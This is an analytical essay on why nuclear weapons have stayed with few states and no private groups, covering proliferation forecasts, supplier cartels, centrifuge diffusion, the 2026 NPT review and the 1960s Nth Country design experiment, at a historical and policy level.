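# Do Dangerous Technologies Stay with a Few? Nuclear Weapons, Private Groups and the Evidence of Non-Use

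## The question: why has no private group had a nuclear weapon?

Nuclear weapons get their explosive force from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. Ten states have built them since 1945, and nine have them today. Private groups are organisations that are not governments, such as terrorist groups, sects, criminal networks, companies and small circles of individuals. As far as outsiders know, no private group has ever had a nuclear weapon. Specialists in terrorism and arms control disagree about why. Some think the groups able to build a bomb did not want to set one off, while others think no group has ever been able to build one.

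In 1982 Thomas Schelling, an American economist and nuclear strategist, wrote that "an organization that is not a national government may acquire a few nuclear weapons" in the 1980s or, failing that, in the 1990s. In a newspaper article of 2005, the year he shared the Nobel prize in economics, he still listed "possibly some terrorist bodies" beside Iran and North Korea as the next possessors. In 2011 he wrote an essay for the Chicago Project on Security and Terrorism, which had asked scholars what they had learned since the attacks of September 11, 2001. In the opening, which the political scientist Erik Voeten quotes, Schelling admits that he had hedged about the 1980s but had sounded "pretty firm" about the 1990s. He knew of no terrorist organisation that had acquired a nuclear weapon, and he thought the world would have heard if one had. He could not recall any knowledgeable colleague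 who had found his expectation outlandish, and he concluded, "Something needs to be explained!"

Schelling's explanation in 2011 listed the steps a group would have to complete to build a working weapon. In the blog post *Nuclear Terrorism*, Robert Farley granted that this list explained a good deal, but asked why nobody had drawn it up in 1982, when experts could already have seen the obstacles. He considered two answers and found neither satisfactory. Forecasters sometimes exaggerate a threat on purpose, as he believed had happened with predictions of an Iranian bomb, but he saw no sign that Schelling had done so. Alternatively, the debate may have opened up to people outside a small circle of experts. But Farley thought the best account of the obstacles came from the political scientist John Mueller, who was already "alive and conscious in 1982", so the arrival of new people did not seem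 to explain the delay.

Part of the answer may be that experts agreed less than Schelling remembered. Hansell and Potter, introducing a volume on preventing nuclear terrorism, write that before September 2001 few experts thought large-scale nuclear violence by private groups was likely, or that terrorists were aiming at it. (Schelling had forecast that private groups would acquire nuclear weapons, which is a weaker claim than that they would commit such violence, so both recollections could be right.) In a report released in late November 1985, Brian Jenkins, the chief terrorism analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, called the possibility of terrorists obtaining nuclear weapons "greatly exaggerated", according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Analyst Says Terrorist Attacks Will Spread by Century's End*. *The Threat of Nuclear Terrorism*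 (DeLeon, Hoffman and colleagues, 1988), which Jenkins co-wrote, still judged serious acts of nuclear terrorism unlikely.

But doubters at the time based their doubts mostly on what terrorists wanted. In *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism*, a speech to an arms control conference, Jenkins (1977) reported "general consensus" that some extremist and criminal groups had, or could get, the resources for some kind of nuclear action. The disagreement was about intentions, and he thought it had become almost theological. It ranged from the "Apocalypticians", who held that if something bad can be done, someone bad will do it, to disbelievers who pointed to thirty years without nuclear terrorism and asked for evidence. Jenkins called himself a "prudent agnostic" because he did not know whether terrorists would go nuclear but favoured heavy security in case they did.

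That speech partly answers Farley. The main obstacle, the difficulty of getting the nuclear material, was known in 1977, since Jenkins himself named it. People seem to have given it little weight because they were arguing about something else.

### The argument from non-use

Anyone who accepts the consensus that Jenkins described can turn Schelling's puzzle into an argument about what private groups want:

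1. Private groups have long been able to build a nuclear weapon.
2. No private group has used one.
3. A private group that was able to build a nuclear weapon and willing to use it would have done so.
4. Therefore no private group that was able was also willing.

An earlier version of the third premise appears in Schelling's *Who Will Have the Bomb?* (1984), which held that any government willing to use nuclear weapons and able to obtain them would obtain them, since a government willing to use them would have no scruples about having them. A private group, however, must also judge that a bomb is worth the money, the risk and the wait when it already has weapons that work. Jenkins observed that terrorists generally relied on submachine guns and dynamite and had not reached the limit of what they could do even with those. A group that could build a bomb and had no objection to using one might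 therefore still never try to build one.

The conclusion that no able group was willing follows from the second and third premises alone. It would be true even if no private group had ever been able to build a bomb. It is informative about motives only if the first premise, that able groups existed, is also true, so most of the dispute is about that premise.

In this report, *capability* is an actor's chance of succeeding if it tries to get and use a weapon, given its money, people and materials and the efforts of others to stop it. *Motive* is whether the actor would use a weapon if it had one. *Possession* means having a working weapon, and *use* means attacking with it.

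Capability, as defined above, covers means, opportunity and organisation, which analysts of terrorism often treat separately. In *Nuclear Terrorism*, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison (2018) starts from the detective's list of motive, means and opportunity and adds organisational capability, because people who have the other three can still lack the skill to carry out a plan. He thinks organisational capability has been terrorists' weak point since 2001, while the number of people with a motive to attack the United States has grown. Because capability is a chance of success, being "able" is a matter of degree. A group with one chance in fifty is not clearly able or unable, and the first premise of the argument sets no threshold.

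Another possible reason is that those most willing to use a bomb tend to be the least able to get one. Jenkins thought this was true of mentally disturbed individuals. Organised crime had more of the means, but its leaders would have had to challenge the states in which they made their money. If this pattern is general, the people who would use a bomb are mostly not the people who could build one, and a long run of non-use would follow even if no group had both been able to build a bomb and firmly decided against it.

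The distinction between possession and use matters because Schelling forecast that a private group would acquire the bomb but did not expect the group to explode it. The blog post *Schelling on nuclear terrorism* (2011) reproduces a longer passage of his essay, in which he imagines the builders shut away together for months. They would spend their evenings discussing what the weapon was good for, and would think about it more than any head of government had. He suggests they would conclude that exploding it over a city would "waste" it, when they could instead claim the status of a nuclear power.

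So the absence of an attack does not by itself rule out possession. But a group that wants status from a bomb has to tell someone about it and give them reason to believe it, and nobody has heard from such a group. For the kind of builders Schelling imagined, this silence is better evidence that they have no bomb than the lack of an explosion is.

### The rival reading: nobody could

Mueller rejects the first premise. In a chapter on nuclear alarmism for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, he traces the fear of small groups with atomic bombs back to 1946. That year J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first bombs, contended that three or four men could smuggle the parts of one into New York and destroy the city. Some thirty years later the physicist Theodore Taylor described how comparatively easy it would be to steal nuclear material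 and make a bomb. At times he thought it was already too late to stop a few people from doing so. Mueller notes that four decades after that, no terrorists had succeeded. He thinks this is because the task is very hard. A private group would have to clear a long series of obstacles, and failure at any of them would end the project. If he is right, non-use is evidence of what private groups can do, and we can't infer from it what they would like to do.

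The two readings are hard to separate because difficulty discourages trying. Mueller finds that terrorist groups have shown only limited desire for nuclear weapons and made even less progress towards them, and he suggests that they looked briefly at the possible routes and judged the effort unlikely to succeed. *Fear and Nuclear Terrorism*, an essay from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes the evidence of any terrorist group working seriously to acquire nuclear weapons as "virtually nonexistent", though it cautions that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. A group that wants to destroy a city but thinks it could never get a bomb leaves the same empty record as a group with no such wish, so counting attacks cannot distinguish the two, and counting attempts can do so only partly.

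### Fissile material and the word "buildable"

Much of the disagreement about capability is about fissile material, whose atoms split when struck by neutrons, releasing energy and more neutrons that can split further atoms in a self-sustaining chain reaction. NTI's *Nuclear 101* explains that a reactor releases this energy slowly, while a bomb releases it all at once. The two most important fissile materials are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The numbers identify isotopes, which are variants of an element with different numbers of neutrons. Only a small part of natural uranium is uranium-235, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* notes that natural uranium is not directly usable in a weapon. Bomb-makers almost always use either highly enriched uranium, in which the share of uranium-235 is far higher, or plutonium, which forms in reactors. Radioactive substances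 used in hospitals and industry, such as cobalt and caesium, cannot sustain a chain reaction, so a device that scatters them can contaminate a place but cannot produce a nuclear explosion.

Making fissile material takes an industrial-scale effort, which Mueller considers beyond any stateless group now and for the foreseeable future. Such a group would therefore have to steal the material, buy it or be given it by a state. To build a bomb, it would then have to turn the material into a weapon. Taylor's alarm depended on a private group being able both to get the material and to make the weapon, but someone could think the second fairly plausible and the first very unlikely.

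For the same reason, "buildable" always means buildable by someone at some date. The United States could build a nuclear weapon in 1945 and the Soviet Union could in 1949, but neither fact settles what a sect or a criminal network could do then or now. Jenkins's first conclusion was that "it can be done", but he told his audience that he was choosing the word "could" on purpose, because theoretical feasibility was very different from someone actually attempting it. When he listed what existing groups might manage, he put a bomb last, with the words "possibly even". He also expected the answer to change, since plutonium might become easier to obtain, or new techniques might allow more actors to produce fissile material. If the first premise is only that private groups "have long been able" to build a bomb, it specifies neither a group nor a year, and it is easier to believe than a version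 that specifies both.

### From nuclear weapons to other technologies

Nuclear weapons are a prominent example of a very destructive technology that has stayed in few hands. The dispute about them matters today mainly because people want to know whether other such technologies will too.

Saying that a technology is in "few hands" can mean that it has few holders, or that only states have it and private groups do not. Neither implies the other, since fifty states might hold a weapon that no private group had, or its only holders might be two states and a sect. Nuclear weapons have so far been in few hands in both senses. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts nine states with nuclear weapons and notes that no private group is believed ever to have had any.

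Bostrom attributes the absence of privately held nuclear weapons largely to luck. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough for a nuclear explosion. Secrecy would have failed sooner or later, he argues, and many cities would have been destroyed by nihilists, extortionists, people with a grievance and people who merely wanted to see what would happen. He needs to assume only that there are a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. In the actual world, they could not get fissile material. "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard", he writes, and he sees no guarantee of the same luck with later inventions, singling out synthetic biology.

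If Bostrom and Mueller are right about the cause, the nuclear record gives no reason to expect private groups to hold back from a weapon that is easy to make. (Mueller nevertheless thinks the fear of nuclear terrorism is overblown, while Bostrom worries about future technologies.) If instead some private groups have been able to get a nuclear weapon all along and have held back, there is some reason to hope that such groups would hold back from other dangerous technologies too.

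Even then, the hope would apply only to a certain sort of group. Schelling argued in 1984 that an organisation with "the brains and the money and the teamwork and the discipline" to build a bomb would also have time and reason to think carefully about what to do with it. If a weapon required none of those qualities, people who lack them could build it too. Jenkins had made much the same point about the disturbed individuals he described, who could become nuclear terrorists only if they became far more capable or if there were a change in the world "that made the task much easier to accomplish".

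Michael Nielsen applied this line of thought to artificial intelligence in a 2025 talk. The usual debate about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is about whether it would escape human control. Nielsen thinks the more basic danger is the power it would confer, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. Lower barriers would immediately help a group that lacked only the means to get a nuclear weapon, but not one that never wanted it, so how much they matter depends on what has been holding private groups back.

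## How many states built the bomb, and why most that could did not

Government archives record which officials asked for a reactor, who refused to sell it and what ministers said privately about a bomb. Historians can therefore often tell whether a government lacked the means to build a bomb or the wish to have one. This is very hard to do for private groups, which have left much less evidence.

*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) dates the start and end of each country's work on nuclear weapons. It counts about thirty-one countries that at least explored the idea of a weapons programme, and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver. Published summaries of the paper disagree about how many launched a programme. Harvard's Belfer Center says seventeen, while the co-publisher, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, says sixteen.

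On either figure, fourteen or fifteen governments considered a bomb but never started a programme, and another six or seven started one but did not finish. About three in five of the governments that started a programme succeeded. Of those that gave up, about two thirds did so before starting a programme, and so before they met the hardest engineering. That suggests a change of mind more than a failure, though a government may also give up early because its scientists warn that the work will be too hard.

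The ten states that succeeded in building nuclear weapons are the United States, the Soviet Union (whose weapons Russia kept), Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. South Africa dismantled its six warheads in 1989, which leaves nine. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up, but they had not built them and later gave them up.

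### Six decades of forecasts

Few people in the 1960s expected the number of nuclear states to stay so small. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned at a press conference that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud traces the warning to a secret study that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defence, had given him a month earlier. McNamara thought eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought many more could follow as the weapons became cheaper. China and Israel had the bomb by 1973. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and South Africa built its weapons later, but the other four never built any.

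McNamara had also rated how much each government wanted a bomb, and Kennedy left that out. According to Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, McNamara rated China's motivation as high, Israel's and Egypt's as moderate to high and West Germany's as moderate. He called the others low or unclear. The ratings did better than the list, since the two countries on it that he thought keenest were the two that had the bomb within the decade. (They were far from perfect. Egypt never built a bomb, and India did.)

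Yusuf surveyed about sixty years of forecasts, using declassified American intelligence estimates and English-language scholarship. He found that forecasters expected far more nuclear states than appeared, and that independent experts overestimated the number by more than the intelligence agencies did. The agencies became as pessimistic as the experts only after China's first nuclear test in 1964. The table gives some of the forecasts he describes.

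| Forecast | Expectation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 1957 | Canada, France and Sweden could build a bomb within ten years | France built one |
| National Planning Association, 1960 | Twelve countries could build a few bombs within five years | France and China built them in that time |
| McNamara, 1963 | Eight new nuclear states might emerge within ten years | Two in that time and two later |
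| US intelligence, 1966 | Only India was in a position to build a bomb in the next several years | India tested a device in 1974 |
| Leonard Beaton, 1966 | Eight new nuclear states between 1975 and 1985, and 32 potential ones by 1995 | Two of the eight, Pakistan and South Africa, built weapons |
| CIA, 1975 | Ten more countries had the potential and the incentives | Pakistan and South Africa built weapons |

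Yusuf counts the 1966 intelligence estimate as a success, although Robichaud says Israel secretly built a bomb in 1967. North Korea, the third country to get the bomb after 1974, was not among the ten countries on the CIA's list. Every country that built a bomb had been on someone's list at some point, but that shows little forecasting skill when lists were as long as Beaton's.

Yusuf thinks the early forecasters went wrong partly because they looked at technology and neglected intent. The National Planning Association, for instance, scored countries on indices of industrial and technical capability. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960, when only a handful of countries had the bomb, that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. His claim may already have been false, because Beaton and John Maddox calculated in 1962 that Canada had been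 able to build a bomb since 1957. Later forecasters expected each new bomb to set off others. In 1977 Lewis Dunn and William Overholt sketched five such chains, including one that began in Japan and ended in Spain.

The forecasters expected too many governments to try to build the bomb, but they underestimated how quickly two determined ones, the Soviet Union and China, could succeed. In August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, American intelligence still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for it. The agencies also misjudged China's progress, and the material in its first bomb surprised them.

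### Restraint from the supply side

Explanations of restraint can focus on what governments could not get (the supply side) or did not want (the demand side). On the supply side, the main obstacle for governments, as for private groups, is getting fissile material. Enrichment plants produce it by raising the share of uranium-235 in uranium, and reprocessing plants by extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both kinds of plant have civilian uses, so for many years governments could hope to buy them openly.

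The United States and the Soviet Union tried to control this trade with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It allows five states to have nuclear weapons for the time being: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear materials. In return, they may have civilian nuclear technology. Robichaud likens the early treaty to a white picket fence, because it had little means of enforcement and many of the most important countries stayed outside it.

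Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that the great powers' ability to stop other countries from selling nuclear technology mattered more. When many countries sell it, a buyer can play them off against one another, and a seller that insists on strict inspections loses the contract. The great powers can prevent this by organising the sellers into a cartel with common rules, but they have to cooperate to do so. The theory therefore predicts many new nuclear states in the early Cold War, when the two superpowers were bitter rivals, fewer after their relations improved in the 1970s, and no growth in the total once the United States had no equal.

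To test the theory, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of nearly 1,700 reactors and enrichment or reprocessing plants. Seven of the ten nuclear states appeared between 1945 and 1974, before there was an effective cartel, and two between 1975 and 1990. From 1991 to 2014, North Korea joined and South Africa left. The turning point was India's 1974 test, which used plutonium made with a Canadian reactor and American reprocessing technology. In 1975 the superpowers brought the main sellers together in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agreed not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that had none, and to demand intrusive inspections if such a sale went ahead anyway.

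South Korea is Gheorghe's best case. In 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that America's allies would have to do more for their own defence. Alarmed, President Park Chung-hee set out to get at least the ability to build a bomb at short notice. His government approached Canada for reactors and France for a reprocessing plant, and American analysts thought South Korea could have a weapon within ten years. The United States then pressed France to withdraw its offer, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless Seoul dropped the French deal. Washington also threatened to cut off financing for reactors that South Korea had already bought from American firms. Under this pressure, Seoul began to back down in January 1976 and gave up the effort by 1981.

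Gheorghe's Romanian case is less clear. In 1967 Romania's prime minister told Soviet leaders that his country had no plans for nuclear weapons because it could not build them, and added, "If it could, it probably would." Romania bought what it could from competing Western sellers and extracted some plutonium in 1985, but it lacked the foreign help it needed for a full-sized plant. She credits the cartel with ending the effort. But Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator behind the effort, fell in 1989, and the new government may not have shared his ambition.

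The pattern across the three periods is weaker evidence than the South Korean documents. Only ten states have built the bomb, and those with the strongest reasons to want it, starting with the superpowers, would probably have come first whatever the sellers did. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009), a statistical study, supports Gheorghe by finding that sensitive nuclear transfers were an important determinant of who got the bomb. But governments that want a bomb are also the most likely to look for help, so some of the apparent effect of the help may come from their desire for the bomb.

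### Kemp's centrifuge study

Controls on sales matter less if a country can make fissile material itself. It can do this with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that American officials began to treat the centrifuge as a serious risk in 1960. One State Department adviser warned that if somebody developed the process without secrecy, a number of countries could use it, openly or in secret. The United States came to deny the technology to other countries.

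In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp asked whether such denial could still work. Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had advised the State Department, traced the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. He also studied what the machine requires and drew on once-secret American and British government assessments. In a *3 Questions* interview with MIT News, he spoke of 21 programmes and said he and his colleagues had interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran.

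According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp counted fourteen countries that had acquired centrifuges with only minimal technical and human resources. He thought many or most developing countries could now assemble the same resources. He concluded that limited access to technology had once held states back, but that this barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s because ordinary industry improved while the centrifuge stayed the same. In his view, nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could cover, and a secret programme would be very hard to detect.

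Many of the countries that developed centrifuges on their own, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Kemp told MIT News that most had stopped short, apparently content to have the capability in case they needed it later. The weakest premise of the argument from non-use is that capable groups existed. Kemp offers separate evidence that capable states did, so their restraint is some evidence of what they wanted. He offers no such evidence for private groups. The programmes he studied were run by governments, and he told MIT News that the part that remains hard is running a research and development effort.

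Kemp writes that their own political and bureaucratic institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq, but he expects this to matter in only a small subset of future cases. The political scientist Jacques Hymans gave the problem more weight in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), arguing that rulers who interfere with their scientists tend to wreck their own programmes. If Hymans is right, a fairly large group of countries may have the industry for a bomb but not the institutions. Also, Kemp's sample includes only countries that chose to develop centrifuges, which were probably better equipped to do so than the average country.

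The record of successful states raises a more serious objection. If centrifuges are so easy to make at home, it is odd that states that badly wanted a bomb bought technology abroad. Gheorghe finds that the nuclear market contributed to eight of the ten successful programmes, and that North Korea and Iran both obtained enrichment technology from Pakistan (much of it through the network of the engineer A.Q. Khan). One reply is that buying is quicker and surer than inventing, even for a country that could do either. In that case, controls mostly delay programmes. But delay can matter a good deal because governments and their fears change, as in Romania, where the dictator fell before his programme had got very far.

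*Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a favourable response published on the foreign-policy site LobeLog, accepted the case in Kemp's study for relying less on supply restrictions and more on governments' motives. But it noted that the issue had divided American nuclear specialists since 1945 and that one article was unlikely to settle it. Kemp seems to have shown that export controls cannot permanently stop a competent state that is willing to work alone, but he has not shown that they made little difference to the states that tried to buy what they needed.

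### Why capable governments stopped

Nuclear latency is a state's ability to build nuclear weapons quickly if it decided to. Robichaud estimates that two dozen countries have some degree of it. Developing it deliberately is called hedging, which South Korea tried in the 1970s. The NPT lets members run enrichment and reprocessing plants for peaceful purposes under inspection, so a government can come close to a bomb without breaking the treaty. Stopping there gives it some of the reassurance of a bomb with much less of the trouble.

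One reason states hold back from building a bomb is that a powerful ally protects them. American intelligence judged in 1960 that European countries able to build nuclear weapons would not do so as long as they trusted American protection. South Korea's behaviour fits this well, since its interest in a bomb grew when American protection seemed to weaken. But Britain and France were American allies and still built bombs, while Sweden and Switzerland built none even without such an alliance. Protection evidently reduces the temptation, but other things must matter too.

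Expense is another reason, though it has not stopped poor countries whose governments cared enough, such as Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan's leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said that his people would eat grass if they had to. For most governments, the political drawbacks are larger than the financial ones. Kemp suggests that a country with good economic and security ties to the United States and its friends will usually prefer to keep them, especially if nobody is threatening it. Sanctions and the fear of attack also deter governments. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007.

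Robichaud thinks a norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may matter more than any of this. The NPT now has 191 members, and all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean belong to a treaty that bans nuclear weapons from their region. Such promises also reassure neighbours, who might otherwise arm out of fear of one another. The norm's effect is hard to measure, because a government that does not want a bomb loses nothing by signing, and its later restraint then looks like obedience to the treaty.

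Other scholars focus on leaders. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Hymans argued that few leaders want the bomb, and that those who do tend to combine fear of an outside enemy with great pride in their nation's ability to stand up to it. Etel Solingen, in *Nuclear Logics* (2007), looked at how leaders stay in power. Those who depend on foreign trade and investment have a lot to lose from a nuclear programme, and she used this to explain why East Asian governments mostly gave up the idea while several in the Middle East pursued it. In *When Leaders Matter* (2013), Fuhrmann and Horowitz argued that leaders' experience before taking office matters, and that former rebels are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

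These explanations imply different outcomes if bombs became easy to make. The kind of leader Hymans thinks is typical would still not want one. A leader deterred by the expense might reconsider, and so might one who had feared sanctions, if a quick and secret programme could avoid them. Part of what specialists count as demand-side restraint therefore depends on building a bomb being slow and hard to hide, so not all of it is evidence that states would forgo a weapon that was easy to make.

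My reading of the record would be misleading if it made one side the winner.

Most of the governments that stopped pursuing a bomb seem to have decided that they could do without one. Foreign obstruction was decisive in fewer cases, such as South Korea's. Even there, obstruction and the government's own choice worked together, because the threats that persuaded Seoul to stop came from the ally whose protection it needed.

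### The self-defeating forecast

John Mueller treats warnings like Kennedy's as alarmism that events have proved wrong. Graham Allison has replied that Kennedy's warning helped produce the treaty that kept it from coming true. On this view, Kennedy described where the world was heading, and people were frightened and changed course, so it is unfair to hold the result against him.

A self-defeating forecast and a mistaken one both end with fewer nuclear states than the forecaster expected. To tell them apart for certain, we would have to know what would have happened without the warning, but one clue is whether the forecaster said that the outcome depended on policy. McNamara did, at least in his title, "The Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons with and without a Test Ban Agreement". Kennedy, too, was speaking of a possibility.

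Many of the countries in the forecast were not heading for a bomb even before anyone acted to stop them. In 1960 American intelligence thought that Italy, Norway, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and Belgium would be capable of building nuclear weapons but saw no interest in any of them. That was three years before Kennedy's warning and eight before the treaty, so neither can have caused the lack of interest. Yet Kennedy's forecast could come true only if countries like these built the bomb. Four states had it in March 1963, and McNamara's eight would have made twelve, still three short of the low end of Kennedy's range.

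The treaty may also have owed little to Kennedy's warning in particular. The United Nations General Assembly had called for such an agreement in 1961, on a proposal from Ireland, and serious negotiations began in 1965, after the Chinese test had alarmed both superpowers. Allison's reply is more convincing if "the warning" means the general fear of the time, which Kennedy voiced and no doubt strengthened.

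*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) gives a more exact version of the idea. It starts from the old belief that more civilian nuclear programmes would mean more nuclear-armed states. Because officials believed this, they watched such programmes closely and made them depend on good behaviour. A country with a civilian programme is therefore more likely to be caught if it also works on a bomb, and has more to lose from sanctions. The article therefore calls the old belief at least partly a "self-defeating prophecy". This version can be checked because it specifies the measures and how they should have changed a government's calculations.

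The same demand applies to Allison. In 1975, five years after the treaty came into force, the CIA still named ten countries with the potential and incentives to go nuclear, and eight of them never did. A defender can say that this forecast also helped to prevent what it predicted, since the suppliers' cartel was taking shape at the time. There is documentary support for this in the case of South Korea, which was on the CIA's list. But if a defender says this about every failed forecast, without saying which government changed its plans and why, no evidence can count against any forecaster. Kennedy's warning seems to have been wrong about the many countries that had never been keen on the bomb, and perhaps useful about the few that were. People who forecast nuclear terrorism can make the same defence, but they need the same kind of evidence for it.

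### The position in late 2026

The number of nuclear-armed states is still nine. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. Russia and the United States hold around 83 per cent of the stockpiled warheads. China has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other state, and North Korea may have assembled around 60. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. SIPRI expects the worldwide total, which has fallen since the Cold War, to start rising.

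Concentration here refers to how few countries have the bomb, so more warheads in the same nine countries do not reduce it. But Gheorghe also predicted a sharp increase in the number of countries seeking and getting the bomb as the world moved from American dominance to rivalry among several great powers. She dated the start of that shift to about 2014 and thought the suppliers' cartel was weakening by 2019, when China, Russia and the United States could not agree on whether to admit India and Pakistan. No new nuclear state has appeared since, but this counts only mildly against her theory because a programme can take well over a decade.

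The NPT is in trouble. Its members meet every five years or so to review it, and their last three conferences ended without an agreed document, most recently in New York on 22 May 2026. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that a major reason was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused to accept it, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talk of disarmament. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out that the treaty's obligations remain in force, but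 added that the nuclear powers were wrong to assume that others would keep their promises regardless.

Iran's own nuclear status is hard to establish. The United States and Israel attacked the country in June 2025 and went to war with it again on 28 February 2026. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that, at the close of the conference, the American delegate accused Iran of denying the IAEA access and information while holding uranium enriched to levels with no civilian purpose. The Iranian delegate said that his country had obviously had no nuclear activity when it was attacked. If inspectors do lack access, outsiders cannot reliably tell how much material and equipment survived. The war may lead some other governments to decide that hedging invites an attack, and others to decide that Iran's mistake was to stop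 short of a bomb. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, says that influential voices, including some world leaders, now recommend nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack.

Several American allies are less sure of American protection than they were. Germany and other European states want to add arrangements with France and Britain to those they have with the United States, and President Emmanuel Macron said in March 2026 that France was already in talks. Tytti Erasto, a researcher at SIPRI, told DW that nuclear policy had changed drastically in Finland and Sweden since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and the two countries joined NATO. Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament in March 2025 that Poland should pursue the most modern capabilities, including ones related to nuclear weapons, and President Andrzej Duda asked the United States to station some of its nuclear weapons there.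 Most of this European discussion concerns sharing or hosting another country's weapons, which would not add to the nine nuclear-armed states.

South Koreans are debating whether to build a bomb of their own. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that the country might build one if the North Korean threat grew, and opinion polls have regularly found a majority in favour. To do so, South Korea would have to leave the NPT or break it, and would risk its trade and its alliance with the United States. Much the same pressure ended its first attempt in the 1970s. But that attempt depended on France and Canada agreeing to sell it nuclear technology, and if Kemp is right about centrifuges, a second attempt would not depend on such sales.

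## Designing a bomb from public information

Kemp thinks nearly any state could now make its own fissile material, but it would still need a design for a weapon. In the early 1960s nobody outside the few nuclear states had seen such a design, and American officials did not know how much that held other countries back. Scientists had published a great deal since 1945 about nuclear reactions, reactors and explosives, and someone who read enough of it might not need the secret designs.

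People suspected from the start that a bomb could be designed from public information. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government issued the Smyth report, a technical history of the wartime bomb project that left out the most sensitive parts. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, in Physics Today, describes seminars that a group of Pennsylvania physicists held to see what non-experts could learn from that report and from prewar papers on fission. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) records that General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, testified in 1945 that the "big secret" was "that the thing went off". Groves thought that the most useful thing physicists could be told was that a bomb was possible.

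### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the American government, began an experiment to test whether "a few capable physicists" with no knowledge of nuclear weapons could produce a "credible weapon design" from unclassified sources alone. Intelligence analysts had worried about a "4th country" with the bomb until France became the fourth in 1960, and then wrote of the "Nth country", meaning any further one. Most of what outsiders know about the experiment comes from its 1967 summary report, which the Energy Department partly declassified in 1995, and from further records that the National Security Archive (2025) published.

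The laboratory gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates and held one-year appointments. A third new physicist, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Their weapon had to have a "militarily significant" explosive force, so that a small nation with a few such weapons would have more influence in its dealings with other countries.

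The three physicists could use published material and ask for unclassified computing and technical help. A committee of laboratory staff oversaw them and communicated with them only in writing, because a weapons designer who talked to them in person might give something away. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the summary report, mentioned "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" as well-known ways of leaking a secret. The physicists still needed security clearances, because under American law any weapon design they came up with would be secret from the moment they thought of it.

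The physicists' isolation was not perfect. In an appendix, they discussed possible security leaks they had noticed at the laboratory and in the open literature, though government reviewers have removed the details. They also had help that a real Nth country would lack. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), when they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and bomb designers whose names they did not know calculated the result and sent it back. This was a sensible substitute for a test site, but a government starting from nothing would have to do the tests itself and might get some of them wrong without realising it.

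Of the two types of bomb that the United States had dropped on Japan, the physicists chose the one that was harder to design. They thought a country could develop it further, and they admitted that the harder problem also appealed to them. They had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and finished the final draft of their report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. A "hypothetical test" followed in April 1967. They judged their design "credible without a test", but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without test explosions.

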